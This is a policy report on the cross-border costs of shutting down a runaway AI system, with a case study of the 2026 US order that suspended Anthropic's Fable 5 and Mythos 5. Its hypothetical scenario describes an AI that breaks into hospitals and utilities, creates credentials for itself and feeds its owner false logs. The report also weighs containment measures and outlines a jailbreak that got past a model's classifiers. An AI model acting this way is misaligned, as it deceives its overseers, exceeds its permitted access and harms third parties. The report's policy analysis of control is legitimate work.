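# Who bears the international costs of containing a runaway AI system

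## How stopping an AI system can harm other countries

A runaway AI system is one that keeps acting after its operators have lost control of it. To stop it, a company or government might close its accounts, withdraw the model behind it, shut a data centre or cut off the electricity. People in other countries use the same models, keep records in the same data centres and earn their living from the chips inside them. A shutdown in one country can therefore harm countries that neither built the system nor had a say in the decision. A side-effect is any loss or gain that a measure causes beyond its effect on the AI system.

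No state has yet had to stop a runaway AI system at national scale, so the evidence comes from partly similar events, such as cloud outages and export bans, and from researchers' plans for such an emergency.

Stopping an AI system in one country can harm others because AI computing is concentrated in a few countries, and most of the world rents capacity located there. *Geopolitics of AI*, a regularly updated set of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts 72% of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, cites an Oxford analysis that found data centres fit for advanced AI development in only 32 countries.

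### Loss of control and containment

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for the American research institute RAND, defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight no longer adequately constrains an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, adopts that wording and distinguishes loss of control from misuse by a human operator and from ordinary technical failure. In those two cases a court or regulator can order the system's owner to act, but a runaway system may have no such owner.

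Other definitions are stricter. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) counts only cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that there be no clear path back to control, but includes control that people give up passively by handing over more and more decisions. Passive loss of control complicates a shutdown because the reliance that erodes control also makes switching the system off expensive.

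The RAND wording best suits a study of side-effects, because even a system that its developer could still switch off may have users abroad, but it is vague. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, so one government could shut down a system that another country's hospitals use while the two governments still disagree about whether there is an emergency.

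Containment means stopping or limiting the system, and a containment measure is any action taken to do so, from revoking an account to attacking the hardware. Gruetzemacher describes it as denying the system what it needs to operate: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. Containment does not require destroying the system, which may survive in a dormant state. If the authorities restore service before eradicating it, they undo the containment. An operator might therefore contain a system in an hour but leave foreign users without service for weeks while searching for hidden copies.

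### The ladder of measures

Colgan and colleagues rank the possible responses in six levels, from watching the system to cutting its electricity. Their paper covers American authorities and sites.

| Measure | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the firm deploying the system | The system conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
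| Voluntary network disconnection and revoking of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The system holds accounts or access keys that no human knows about |
| Model shutdown | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
| Facility shutdown | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| Compelled network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, operator of the building | One missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
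| Cutting the electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system reaches computers abroad |

Monitoring a runaway AI system does little harm to people in other countries. Revoking its credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it use other services, mostly affects whoever shares the account. Shutting down a model affects all its customers, in every country. Anthropic shut down two of its models in June 2026 after a US export-control order, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) treats this as a warning to states that depend on American AI. Closing a facility also stops everything else running in the building, which may have nothing to do with AI. Disconnecting networks can cut off neighbours who share the route. Colgan and colleagues rank cutting the electricity last because it is the least precise and most damaging option,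 and they conclude that American officials could not legally do it quickly.

Their worked scenario shows how less disruptive measures can fail. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a data centre shared by many companies. Over several weeks, the system breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and creates new credentials for itself as it goes. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and feeds its owner false logs. Revoking its credentials fails because nobody has a full list of its access, and the model's developer can't shut it down because the licence gives the developer no control over the adapted version. The remaining options are to act on the building, its network connections or its power supply, all of which the other tenants also depend on.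 Those tenants and the system's victims could be in several countries.

Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so a runaway system could hide at more sites than could have produced it, and those sites are smaller and harder to spot. Officials who cannot tell which building to close may have to close several. Gruetzemacher expects the number of closures needed to jump suddenly once an incident is too big for one data centre, because it would likely involve many copies of the system and closing two or three sites would probably not be enough. He sorts measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. The mildest class affects a single facility at most, the middle class affects whole cloud regions and national networks, and the most severe includes shutting down power and production, which would probably affect food, water and medical supplies for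 billions of people.

The harm an intervention does abroad depends on its breadth as well as its level. *AI Kill Switches*, a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that action at each level can be narrow or broad (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026). A network operator can block one internet address or sever links between many. A data centre can lose one chip or all of them. Withdrawing a popular model worldwide could thus hurt more foreigners than cutting the power to one small building, although it is three levels lower. The guide advises officials to look for the least disruptive measure that will halt the incident, and to find out who has technical control over that measure, since this may not be the system's developer. The advice is sensible but doesn't specify whose disruption counts, and an official who answers to domestic voters may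 well choose the measure that disrupts those voters least.

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cut-off is probably technically trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") but that a global one is almost impossible. If a system escapes a power cut by moving to computers abroad, another government must then choose its own way to respond.

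### Five routes across a border

Stopping an AI system can harm other countries most quickly through the loss of services. When a model or a cloud region is shut down, foreign users lose access at the same moment as domestic ones. *US cloud dominance risks European security* (Dawn, 2026), an Agence France-Presse report, describes a study by the Future of Technology Institute, a Brussels think tank, which found that more than three-quarters of European countries use American cloud services for vital national security functions. The institute judged 16 of the 28 countries it studied, including Germany, Poland and Britain, to be at high risk from a deliberate American cut-off. The study concerns political coercion. A safety shutdown would have a different motive and might come with more warning, but a ministry that lost its cloud provider would be in much the same position.

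Countries that supply AI hardware lose orders more slowly. AI hardware and related products make up more than a tenth of world trade in goods, the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Kristalina Georgieva, said in October 2026, according to *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026), a report in the Chinese financial daily 中国证券报. The United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net import demand for chips and other AI equipment, according to Kurtenbach's *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Among the sellers, South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand beat the IMF's growth forecasts for the first quarter of 2026 by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while the rest of the world fell short by 0.3, according to Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026). South Korea grew at an annualised 7.5%, against a projected 1.8%. These figures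 suggest how much such economies depend on AI, but they don't predict how much they would lose in a shutdown. Taking a model offline for a weekend is unlikely to lead to any cancelled chip orders, but a long ban on running or expanding data centres could.

Investment could fall even where no service stops. The IMF warned in the April 2026 edition of its *World Economic Outlook* that lower expectations of AI profits could reduce investment and set off an abrupt correction in financial markets. By October, 中国证券报 reports, the fund was describing a sequence in which disappointed expectations slow investment sharply, share prices fall, credit tightens and the shock spreads to economies in the technology supply chain. The fund's account starts with disappointing profits and does not involve a runaway system. A frightening incident followed by strict limits on AI could plausibly start the same sequence,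 which might raise borrowing costs even in a country with hardly any AI industry, though nobody knows by how much.

Military force becomes an option when the system runs on another state's territory and that state cannot or will not stop it. Gruetzemacher notes that no single nation could manage a widely distributed system without either cooperating with other nations or violating their sovereignty, but his framework does not cover the geopolitical consequences. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, says that disrupting AI development by military force might be necessary in extreme cases, as in the most forceful efforts against nuclear proliferation. That passage concerns enforcing an agreed limit on development, which leaves more time for diplomacy than an escaped system would. The same paper warns that active conflict could increase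 the pressure to build more advanced AI, in which case an attack that stopped one system might speed up the development of another.

A mechanism for shutting down AI systems can damage trust between countries before anyone uses it. In diplomacy, "kill switch" also means a government's power to cut foreigners off from a service, and a device built for safety may look exactly like one built for coercion. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) opposed proposals to put controls on AI chips, partly because foreign users would fear that Washington could unilaterally shut down their computing clusters. It added that American policymakers would be outraged if foreign governments did the same to products used in the United States. The proposals aimed to strengthen export controls rather than to stop runaway systems, but the same worry applies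 to controls built for safety. A buyer who shares it may pay more for inferior equipment from elsewhere, and the original seller loses the customer.

### Which states lose, and which gain

Four roles help sort out who bears these effects. A host state has legal authority over the developer or the data centres concerned, so it is the most likely to decide whether to stop the system. A dependent state relies on AI or cloud services that others control. A supplier state earns a large income from chips, chip-making machines, energy or sites for AI. A rival state competes with the host and can offer the host's customers a replacement.

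Most sizeable countries play more than one of these roles. Japan sells materials and production equipment that American technology depends on, but its own AI plans depend on American chips. According to Brookings, the computing cluster planned for Noetra, Japan's national project for industrial AI, will use about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia and so remain exposed to US jurisdiction. South Korea supplies memory chips and buys American models. Taiwan is the extreme case among suppliers, because almost all the computing power behind leading AI models comes from chips made by a single foundry there, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

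Some states gain when another country's AI system is stopped. The clearest example so far involves restricted access rather than an emergency. In April 2026, while Anthropic was limiting who could use its Mythos model, the Chinese company DeepSeek released two new models with open weights, which means that anyone can download and run them and DeepSeek cannot switch off the copies. The Observer Research Foundation's Middle East office described the month as the most coherent counter-positioning by China's AI sector to date. If a host country shut down its own leading model, models like DeepSeek's would become more attractive. Local AI firms in dependent states might gain customers too.

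Whether a rival gains depends on which measure the host country chooses. China would benefit if an American model were shut down while Chinese ones kept running, but not if the supply of chips were halted. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

### An illustrative measure of lost services

A simple formula helps to show why the largest user of AI need not be the largest loser. It is an illustration and not an established method, and it covers only the first of the five routes, lost services:

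daily loss = value of AI-supported output × share relying on the stopped system × (1 − substitutability)

Substitutability is the share of the lost service that users can replace within a given time, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

Suppose a hypothetical State A produces $100 million of AI-supported output a day. Of that, 80% relies on the stopped system, and users can replace 75% of what they lose. Its daily loss is 100 × 0.8 × 0.25, or $20 million. A hypothetical State B produces $40 million a day, but all of it relies on the system and users can replace 10%. Its daily loss is 40 × 1 × 0.9, or $36 million. State B loses nearly twice as much as State A, although its AI-supported output is less than half as large. It loses 90% of that output, compared with 20% for State A. If users in State B could replace half of what they lose, its loss would fall to $20 million, the same as State A's.

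How much of a lost AI service a country can replace also depends on the containment measure. When a developer withdraws one model, State A's firms can switch to a competitor's. If the authorities close a cloud region that also hosts the competitor's model, State A might be able to replace only 25% of the service, and its loss would triple to $60 million a day even though its reliance on the original system had not changed. Buying from several suppliers gives less protection than it seems to, because the providers of frontier models are concentrated in one or two jurisdictions, as Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* points out. A state can partly avoid that problem by running open-weight models on its own machines, but Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* argues that countries may still want assured access to frontier systems for a few exceptional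 capabilities.

The formula adds up only the output that stops directly. It leaves out knock-on failures, such as a port closing because its customs software is down and factories then running out of parts. Gruetzemacher expects days-long losses of digital infrastructure to cause severe supply-chain shocks, so this omission could easily outweigh everything in the calculation. The formula also leaves out loss of life. An hour without an AI tool may have the same market value in an advertising agency as in an ambulance control room, where people could die as a result. It also leaves out the political damage when a government learns that a foreign official can shut down its tax office.

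### The harm of leaving the system running

These losses must be compared with the harm of doing nothing before they can count as an argument against containment. Gruetzemacher proposes that the damage that justifies a class of measure should be of roughly the same order of magnitude as the damage the measure would cause. This is a reasonable starting point for a single society, but it is harder to apply between states because the harm from the system and the harm from stopping it may fall on different people.

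Suppose the runaway system costs a third country, State C, $80 million a day in thefts and disrupted hospitals, and stopping it costs State A and State B a combined $56 million a day. Stopping it leaves the world $24 million a day better off, but State C gets the whole benefit, and the other two have good reason to object. If instead the only victim is the host state, which is losing $30 million a day, it can end those losses by imposing $56 million a day on others. Unless it owes them something, it has little reason to hesitate.

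The host country may also hesitate to shut down a system when it should. Vermeer told Hall that even where a kill switch is trivial to build, there are incentives not to use it, because a shutdown disrupts operations and hurts competitiveness. If the host's companies would suffer these effects while most of the system's victims were abroad, the host might let the system keep running.

Daily figures also make waiting look better than it is. The system in the Brown scenario adapts faster than its defenders, so it may do more harm tomorrow than today, and at some point no measure will work. But the cost of a shutdown is immediate and fairly certain, while the harm it prevents is an estimate that nobody can ever check. If the alarm was false, foreign users will have borne the losses for no benefit. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, told Hall that people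 would have to decide when to act, potentially before they have all the information.

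## The 2026 suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours Anthropic had switched both off for all customers worldwide. Officials were reacting to a suspected way around Fable 5's safeguards, not to a runaway system. They used an export control, a rule that requires government permission to supply a technology to foreigners. The episode matters because a government order took a frontier model offline worldwide, and the other affected countries had no say.

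The order would not have contained a runaway system, because it restricted who could use the models but let Americans keep running them. Anthropic shut the models down worldwide because it had no way to carry out the narrower instruction. It could also cut off every customer and restore access later, whereas the developer of an escaped system might not control all the copies. The June 2026 suspension is therefore better evidence about how a shutdown affects other countries, and how their governments react, than about how to stop a dangerous system.

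### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix software flaws before attackers can exploit them. Fable 5 was the public version. Its safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking attempts.

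Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was testing Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) bases this account on two people familiar with Amazon. Jassy also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies, worried him.

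Other reports suggest that Amazon's role was less accidental and less decisive. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not disclose those discussions.

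The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A person at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, with no further details. Anthropic did not meet that deadline. The formal directive came by letter at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users worldwide lost access by about 10 p.m., less than five hours later.

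Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the letter. He required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. American export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", so the order also covered foreign residents and Anthropic's foreign employees. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it decided that it could comply only by cutting off everyone.

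Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review of the measure and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler said that such letters do not need their formal sign-off. The State Department, which had no formal right to approve or block the measure, spent part of the summer answering foreign complaints about it.

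The legal basis was weak in several places. The international law firm Mayer Brown points out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it had none. Lutnick also relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia to justify requiring a licence for every foreigner, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for that. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

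### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick wrote that he feared the models could reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. Anthropic's own statements gave some basis for this fear. The company had held back Mythos because of its hacking abilities and offered the public the same model with safeguards. In the government's view, if a user could get past the safeguards, the public had access to the dangerous version.

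Officials also said they had tried a milder remedy first. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI and a frequent critic of Anthropic, wrote that the administration had asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. Some outsiders also blamed the company for the order. A cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) argued that a firm that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

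Distrust had been building for months before the jailbreak. In early 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had named it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic later gave officials a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that were to receive Mythos. The administration approved the list, and the company then added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that one of these was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The *Post* also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic says it quickly cut off a global telecoms company when the government asked. Other reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

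Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, though there is little public evidence for this. Nolan notes that Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and that Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

Anthropic's main objection was that the jailbreak did not expose anything dangerous. By its account, the technique essentially asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The flaws in the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed were minor and already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Before launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped Anthropic try to break the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks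 a wide range of hacking abilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

Anthropic also objected to the standard the order implied. It doubts that any developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so it argued that recalling models over a single narrow jailbreak would halt almost all new releases across the industry. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

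Later evidence mostly supports Anthropic on the technical question. The company ran the same tests on other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to write code exploiting one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, also thought the government's response was out of proportion to the findings, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. If Kimi K2.7 could do the same work, withdrawing Fable 5 did not keep this ability from Chinese intelligence.

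But the government was worried about more than one set of flaws. Officials had about a day to judge what else the same technique might unlock, and a model's developer is not the obvious party to trust on that question. Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, but S&P's report of the hearing gives no findings from any such assessment. The administration was also right that Anthropic could do more. In about two weeks, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It could hardly have done this in 90 minutes, and the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often.

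On the public evidence, much of which comes from Anthropic, the shutdown probably prevented little harm. It therefore burdened foreign users for little or no benefit, even if everyone involved acted in good faith.

### Restoring the models

The models came back in two stages, starting with American organisations. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. The partners included over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

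On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Cybersecurity News reported that the department reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed.

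| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The general public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved American organisations, including their foreign staff |
| From 1 July | The general public | Approved American organisations; Anthropic was still negotiating wider access, including for foreign partners, on 30 June |

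Anthropic also promised to give American officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards. It promised staff and computing power for joint research with the government. The settlement gave other governments no comparable rights, although Anthropic said it hoped the arrangement might become a template for global coordination.

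Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that Anthropic warned would pass some routine coding and debugging work to the older Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users were complaining of tighter limits on coding and blocked answers to basic biology questions. These restrictions affected American and foreign customers alike and continued after the order ended.

### Who lost access, and what they could use instead

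Everyone who used Fable 5 lost access, including the Americans the order was not meant to affect. Anthropic said the model was deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it, but did not say for what. The model had been public for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it.

Anthropic's two statements, Mayer Brown's analysis and the main press accounts of the shutdown contain no figures for losses by country, and it seems that nobody has measured them. Politicians in several countries described the shutdown as proof of a dangerous dependence, but did so without an estimate of what even one hospital or firm had lost.

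For most users, the loss was probably small. Anthropic's older models kept running, including Opus 4.8, the best of them, and GPT-5.5 was still on sale. Customers who had moved to Fable 5 on Tuesday could return to their previous model on Saturday. In the formula for lost services, substitutability was high and the share of output relying on the stopped model was low, so the daily loss should have been a small fraction of all AI-supported output. Substitution would have been harder if every Claude model had been shut down, and much harder if every American frontier model had been.

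Mythos 5 was harder to replace. Anthropic says it can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model, and its users were organisations trying to repair their systems before attackers got in. In their open letter, quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, security experts complained that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. After 26 June, an approved American bank or power company could resume its search for flaws while a foreign one waited. Few organisations had Mythos, so a small number of foreign companies and agencies probably bore the most serious direct loss, in the form of flaws that stayed open for longer. The published accounts give no figure for that loss either.

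Anthropic also suffered losses. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove judged that the risk of the government turning off its models at will could hinder the sale. The host state had hurt its own industry, which later became the main argument that Washington would not lightly do it again.

### Evian and the "trusted partners" idea

The shutdown came three days before G7 leaders met at Evian-les-Bains in France. Several G7 countries depend heavily on American AI. In Canada, three American firms receive about 85% of spending on cloud infrastructure, and another three account for roughly 88% of businesses' use of general-purpose AI models, according to *Sovereign AI* (2026), a report by the Canadian bank RBC.

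The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke first. On the day before the summit, he said that "nobody has done anything wrong" but that Canada would be doing something wrong if it failed to learn the lesson and diversify (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* reports that Carney, a former central banker, compared the risk to the links between banks that spread the 2008 crisis. The comparison fits the problem of shared suppliers, where one failure can reach many institutions that thought they were independent, better than it fits the size of the June losses.

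Emmanuel Macron, the French president and the summit's host, wanted access to the most advanced models. He led talks with leaders and technology executives on how to supply them through trusted partners, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). He argued, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*, that denying these models to allies is itself dangerous, because governments need them to protect energy, water, communications and health networks. He also had a little leverage, having spoken by phone with China's leader, Xi Jinping, before the summit. Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Making China the elephant in the room'*, that the call was an attempt to show the Americans that France had other countries to work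 with.

Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, attended as a guest and made a similar case. In the speech published on his official website, PMINDIA, he said that no country can be secure in cyberspace unless all are, and that democratic nations should have access to frontier models to protect their critical systems. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, appealed to mutual interest, and Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said the technology's potential should be available to all countries but Europe also needed to catch up, according to The National.

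These leaders asked mainly for access to the models. Published accounts of the summit don't mention requests for notice before another cut-off, a share in the decision, or compensation. That is understandable, since the shutdown had lasted less than a week, but those requests would matter more in a real emergency, when the host state could not offer access.

The allies' practical proposal was a "trusted partners" scheme that would let approved countries or companies use the most advanced American models. Representatives of several G7 countries asked Lutnick about it at a dinner on the first evening, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models*. They argued that better-equipped allies would be better at defending themselves against China. The talks were exploratory and produced no agreement that evening. Macron said he expected progress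 within weeks, according to Bitter's *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (2026). The leaders did agree on sharing data, impartial evaluations and common methods for assessing AI models.

The phrase soon reappeared in Washington, but the "trusted partners" in Lutnick's letter of 26 June were American organisations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 on the same day to a short list of government-approved partners. An executive order that Donald Trump signed on 2 June had already used the term for organisations that receive early access to a model, so the Americans had a version of the idea before the allies proposed theirs. The allies wanted a standing right for countries, but the result was a list of companies that one cabinet secretary could change at will.

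American officials assured India in late June that its access to advanced AI would continue, according to the OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026), an automated summary of a *Hindustan Times* report. Such an assurance can calm a diplomatic dispute, but it gives India no right to access and would not bind a commerce secretary who had ninety minutes to act.

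### Pax Silica and Rubio's cable

The EU had a better opportunity to ask for guarantees than most. In late June it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. Reiners (2026) describes the negotiations in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, an article for the Washington-based Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). France dropped its objection to membership after the Americans informally guaranteed that the EU would not have to copy their chip export controls, for example on machines from the Dutch manufacturer ASML. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, then went to Washington to sign. His first request was a guarantee of future access to advanced American chips and AI models, but he did not get even an informal one.

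The EU had protected its exports but not its imports. One reason may be that the United States wanted European help in reducing its dependence on Chinese minerals and could get it without giving up control of its models. The June order also came at a bad time for the EU. Bertuzzi's *AI takes centre stage at G7* notes that it hit Europeans just as Brussels was preparing to join the alliance, and quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, who challenged reporters to find a more trusted partner than Europe.

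European politicians called the order a kill switch. Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, said it showed that the United States has one and is willing to use it. His colleague Aura Salla said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight. In July the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, sent diplomats around the world talking points against this language, in a cable quoted in the Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back on American tech*, a Reuters report. He told them to say that pausing "narrow uses", or asking for 30 days of testing before a release, is not a kill switch, and that the government has no "magic button".

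He was right about the button, since Lutnick could not disable anything himself and needed Anthropic to obey. But the rest of the denial does not describe what happened in June, when the government barred all foreigners from any use of two models, an order the cable did not mention. The denial was also hard to reconcile with what Kessler was telling Congress that same week. Asked how the government could make the next company cooperate with its voluntary testing scheme, he said that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models. A foreign government could reasonably conclude that an American official can stop a model by sending its developer a letter.

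Rubio also told his diplomats to oppose "so-called 'digital sovereignty'". The term usually means a state's ability to run essential digital services without another state's permission. Rubio defined it as a set of measures against American companies, such as restricting their access to markets or charging them network fees. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, made the official case at greater length in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, which argues that a country that insists on building all its own AI will stay a generation behind. He may well be right about that, since few countries could match American spending. Reiners replies that Helberg never addresses why Europeans want sovereignty.

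Those reasons predated the June order. Bitter finds the wish for technological independence already present in earlier G7 discussions and says the order accelerated it. The European Commission had its own package of sovereignty measures in June. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, recalls that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said one aim was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. It would be a mistake to attribute all of Europe's later AI spending to the order.

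### Where the allies turned

By October the EU and Canada were trying to band together to strengthen their bargaining position and explore alternatives to American AI, according to Reiners, who links this to Washington's refusal to give guarantees. They would start far behind, since nearly eight in ten of the AI companies founded in G7 countries in 2025 were American, according to Stanford figures that Osmonbekov cites. A partnership agreement would not give a Canadian hospital a substitute for a frontier model, though over several years the EU and Canada might pay for computing capacity that neither would build alone.

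Chinese open-weight models were a quicker option. A government that runs one on its own machines does not need permission from Washington or Beijing to keep using it. Reiners says Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi perform comparably to American models and cost much less to run, and that Europeans may find them irresistible just as the EU is becoming more suspicious of Chinese technology. Asian technology executives used the June shutdown to advertise their own products, according to the Reuters report on Rubio's cable. As Anthropic's models returned, a Chinese model matched a leading American one on important cybersecurity benchmarks, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back*.

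None of these sources gives a count of customers who switched, so China's gain remains a plausible forecast. American officials took the same risk seriously in the chip market in 2025, when they relaxed controls on selling Nvidia chips to China partly because they feared the controls were shifting sales to Nvidia's Chinese rival, Huawei.

The move to open-weight models would also make containment harder. A ministry that runs its own copy cannot lose access because of a commerce secretary's letter, and for the same reason nobody abroad can withdraw that copy if the model turns out to be dangerous. The June order was meant as a security measure, but it gave other countries a reason to prefer open-weight models.

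### Were the fears overblown?

Reiners thinks Europeans drew the wrong lesson. He describes the order as a knee-jerk response to an alleged jailbreak, made with the only tool the administration had available. He argues that a White House trying to coerce its allies would have less self-destructive ways to do it than ordering the country's most profitable companies to stop serving customers.

Much of what happened in June supports him. American customers lost Fable 5 along with everyone else, American security executives protested, and the government reversed itself in 18 days. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Washington asked any foreign government for anything in exchange for restoring access. Even some Europeans who stood to gain from the anger did not see the suspension as an attack on Europe. Uljan Sharka of the European AI company Domyn said he did not blame Trump and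 that Anthropic's own marketing had forced the government to act.

But the self-inflicted damage arose partly because Anthropic's records did not show its users' nationalities. If they had, the company could have cut off foreigners and kept its American customers, and there would have been less pressure at home to lift the order. The partial return of Mythos 5 on 26 June came close to that arrangement, since approved American organisations regained access while foreign ones were still waiting. The order also gave American developers a reason to check nationality, so that they can comply with the next one without shutting down completely. As more of them do so, Reiners' argument will offer less protection to anyone abroad.

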